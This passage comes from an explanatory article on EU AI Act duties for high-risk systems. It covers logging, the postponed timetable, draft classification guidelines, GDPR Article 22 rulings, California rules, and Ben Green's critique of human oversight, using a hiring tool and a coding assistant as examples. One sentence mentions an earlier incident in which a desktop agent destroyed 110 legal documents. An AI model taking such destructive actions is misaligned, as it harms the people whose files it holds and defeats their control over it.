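Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and let the provider and deployer monitor how it works. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't expressly require a hiring tool's log to include the recruiter's name or whether she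 changed the tool's ranking.

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. If the software company holds all the logs on its own servers, the supermarket chain may have none to show a rejected applicant, so it should arrange access to them in the contract.

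Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

### The new timetable

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed both dates. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first duties were due to apply.

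| Date in the amended Act | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and most bans on particular AI practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

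Industrial machinery follows a separate route. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The amending regulation says that one reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the matching legal duty. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one such standard, on quality management.

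Systems already on sale before the deadline get more time to meet the high-risk duties. For example, a provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that tool after the deadline without meeting those duties, provided that its design doesn't change significantly. Vendors update software often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant, including whether a new underlying model counts if the screens stay the same. The original Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, even if their design never changes. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it is unclear whether the postponement affects public authorities.

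### A human reviewer doesn't make a tool low-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the software company's tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and adding a person doesn't change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't use that oversight to argue that its system isn't high-risk.

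Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because the provider can use it as evidence that a system's job is limited enough to be exempt. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or preparing for an assessment. According to Mayer Brown, a tool that directs someone to relevant data could count as preparatory, but one that makes a specific recommendation could not. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things such as their performance or reliability.

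The European Commission would assess the agents in a hiring tool together if their combined output materially influences decisions about applicants, even if each agent does only part of the work. For example, one might extract facts from applications, another compare them with the job and a third draft rejections.

The Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, although the Act required guidelines by 2 February. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to DLA Piper (2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

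### When is a human step too weak to count?

The EU's GDPR applies to automated decisions about people, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

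Exceptions apply where the automated decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "Confirm" on every result. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

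The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then have no duty to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The same reasoning could well apply to a vendor that scores job applicants for an employer.

The court didn't say how much reliance on a score is too much. As with approval prompts, a high rate of agreement can't show whether recruiters rely too much on the scores, because they may have good reasons to reject most low-scoring applicants.

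The 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from Europe's data protection authorities require a human reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the outcome and who considers all the relevant data. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber staff took part in the process, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

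California has written a similar test into its privacy regulations. From 1 January 2027, covered businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as hiring, without human involvement must meet extra duties, including giving notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The test covers two of the four conditions for effective oversight described earlier, knowledge and power, but doesn't address exhaustion or a manager's pressure to approve.

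Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months, a period that could end before a rejected applicant learns that a tool scored her.

The privacy rules in Article 22 and the California regulations don't cover a decision that a person really reviews. Companies therefore have a reason to add a nominal reviewer, and regulators have to check what reviewers actually do. The AI Act doesn't create this incentive, because adding a reviewer doesn't remove any duties under it.

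### A hiring tool and a coding assistant

| | Tool that ranks job applicants | General coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Yes | Normally no |
| Oversight and a stop control under Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 | Not required |
| Logs kept for at least six months under the Act | From 2 December 2027 | Not required |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Applies now if the score effectively decides | Doesn't apply when the assistant edits or deletes files |

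Some hiring tools fall outside the high-risk category, according to Mayer Brown's summary of the draft guidelines. One example is a tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person could also be exempt, but it would be high-risk if it chose the required qualifications itself.

The coding assistant falls outside the high-risk rules because writing software isn't a listed use. Most agents in the incidents described earlier fall outside them for the same reason. Even if the rules had been in force, the vendor of the desktop agent that destroyed 110 legal documents would probably have had no duty under Article 14 to provide a stop control. The Act sorts systems mainly by the decisions they affect, so an agent that can erase a company's files may face lighter duties than a program that can only rank applicants.

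A general-purpose assistant can still become high-risk in three ways:

- **Its provider markets it for everything.** According to the European Commission, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking CVs.
- **A customer changes its purpose.** If the supermarket chain turns the assistant into a tool for screening applicants, the chain takes on the duties of a provider.
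- **An employer uses it to judge staff.** Annex III also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An assistant sold with a feature that scores programmers on how quickly they approve its changes could therefore be high-risk, though the same assistant without the feature would not.

The Commission's marketing test could cover many popular assistants, since vendors often advertise them as useful for any task. The test is one of the parts of the draft most worth checking in the final version.

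Some rules already apply to ordinary agents. Mayer Brown explains that under the Commission's final transparency guidelines, from July 2026, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. An inbox assistant that answers clients would have to disclose this, but the disclosure doesn't give its owner any more control over the assistant.

### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

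In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms that governments use. He argued that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones and often can't tell the difference, so human oversight doesn't reliably prevent harm.

Green also argues that such rules can do harm. A government agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead.

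The AI Act doesn't rely on human overseers alone. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. Oversight is meant particularly for the risks that remain. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent, trained and supported, rather than merely given a formal power to override that they have no time to use.

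This is a good answer to the charge that the law treats a human signature as sufficient. It is weaker on whether the overseers will catch mistakes, because the Act doesn't expressly require providers to test that. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 20 qualified applicants. If recruiters catch 15 of those mistakes, five remain, but if they catch only two, 18 remain. A test of the tool alone would give the same result in both cases.

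Competence helps, but it may not be enough. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. Under the 2026 amendments, providers and deployers of AI systems in general no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They only have to take measures to support their learning. The stricter requirement for overseers of high-risk systems remains.

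The Act also requires less independent scrutiny than Green wanted. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. The maker of a hiring tool therefore judges its own compliance and then adds the CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its rules. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies must assess its effect on people's rights and describe their oversight measures, but they don't have to prove that the measures work or seek public approval.

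Much depends on how regulators read the word "effectively" in Article 14. They could accept a document that describes the stop button, the training course and the recruiter's right to override. Or they could require results, such as those from a trial in which recruiters review applications with planted scoring errors and the provider reports how many they catch. Requiring results would address much of Green's objection. The standards are unfinished, so such a trial could still be added to them before the duties begin.
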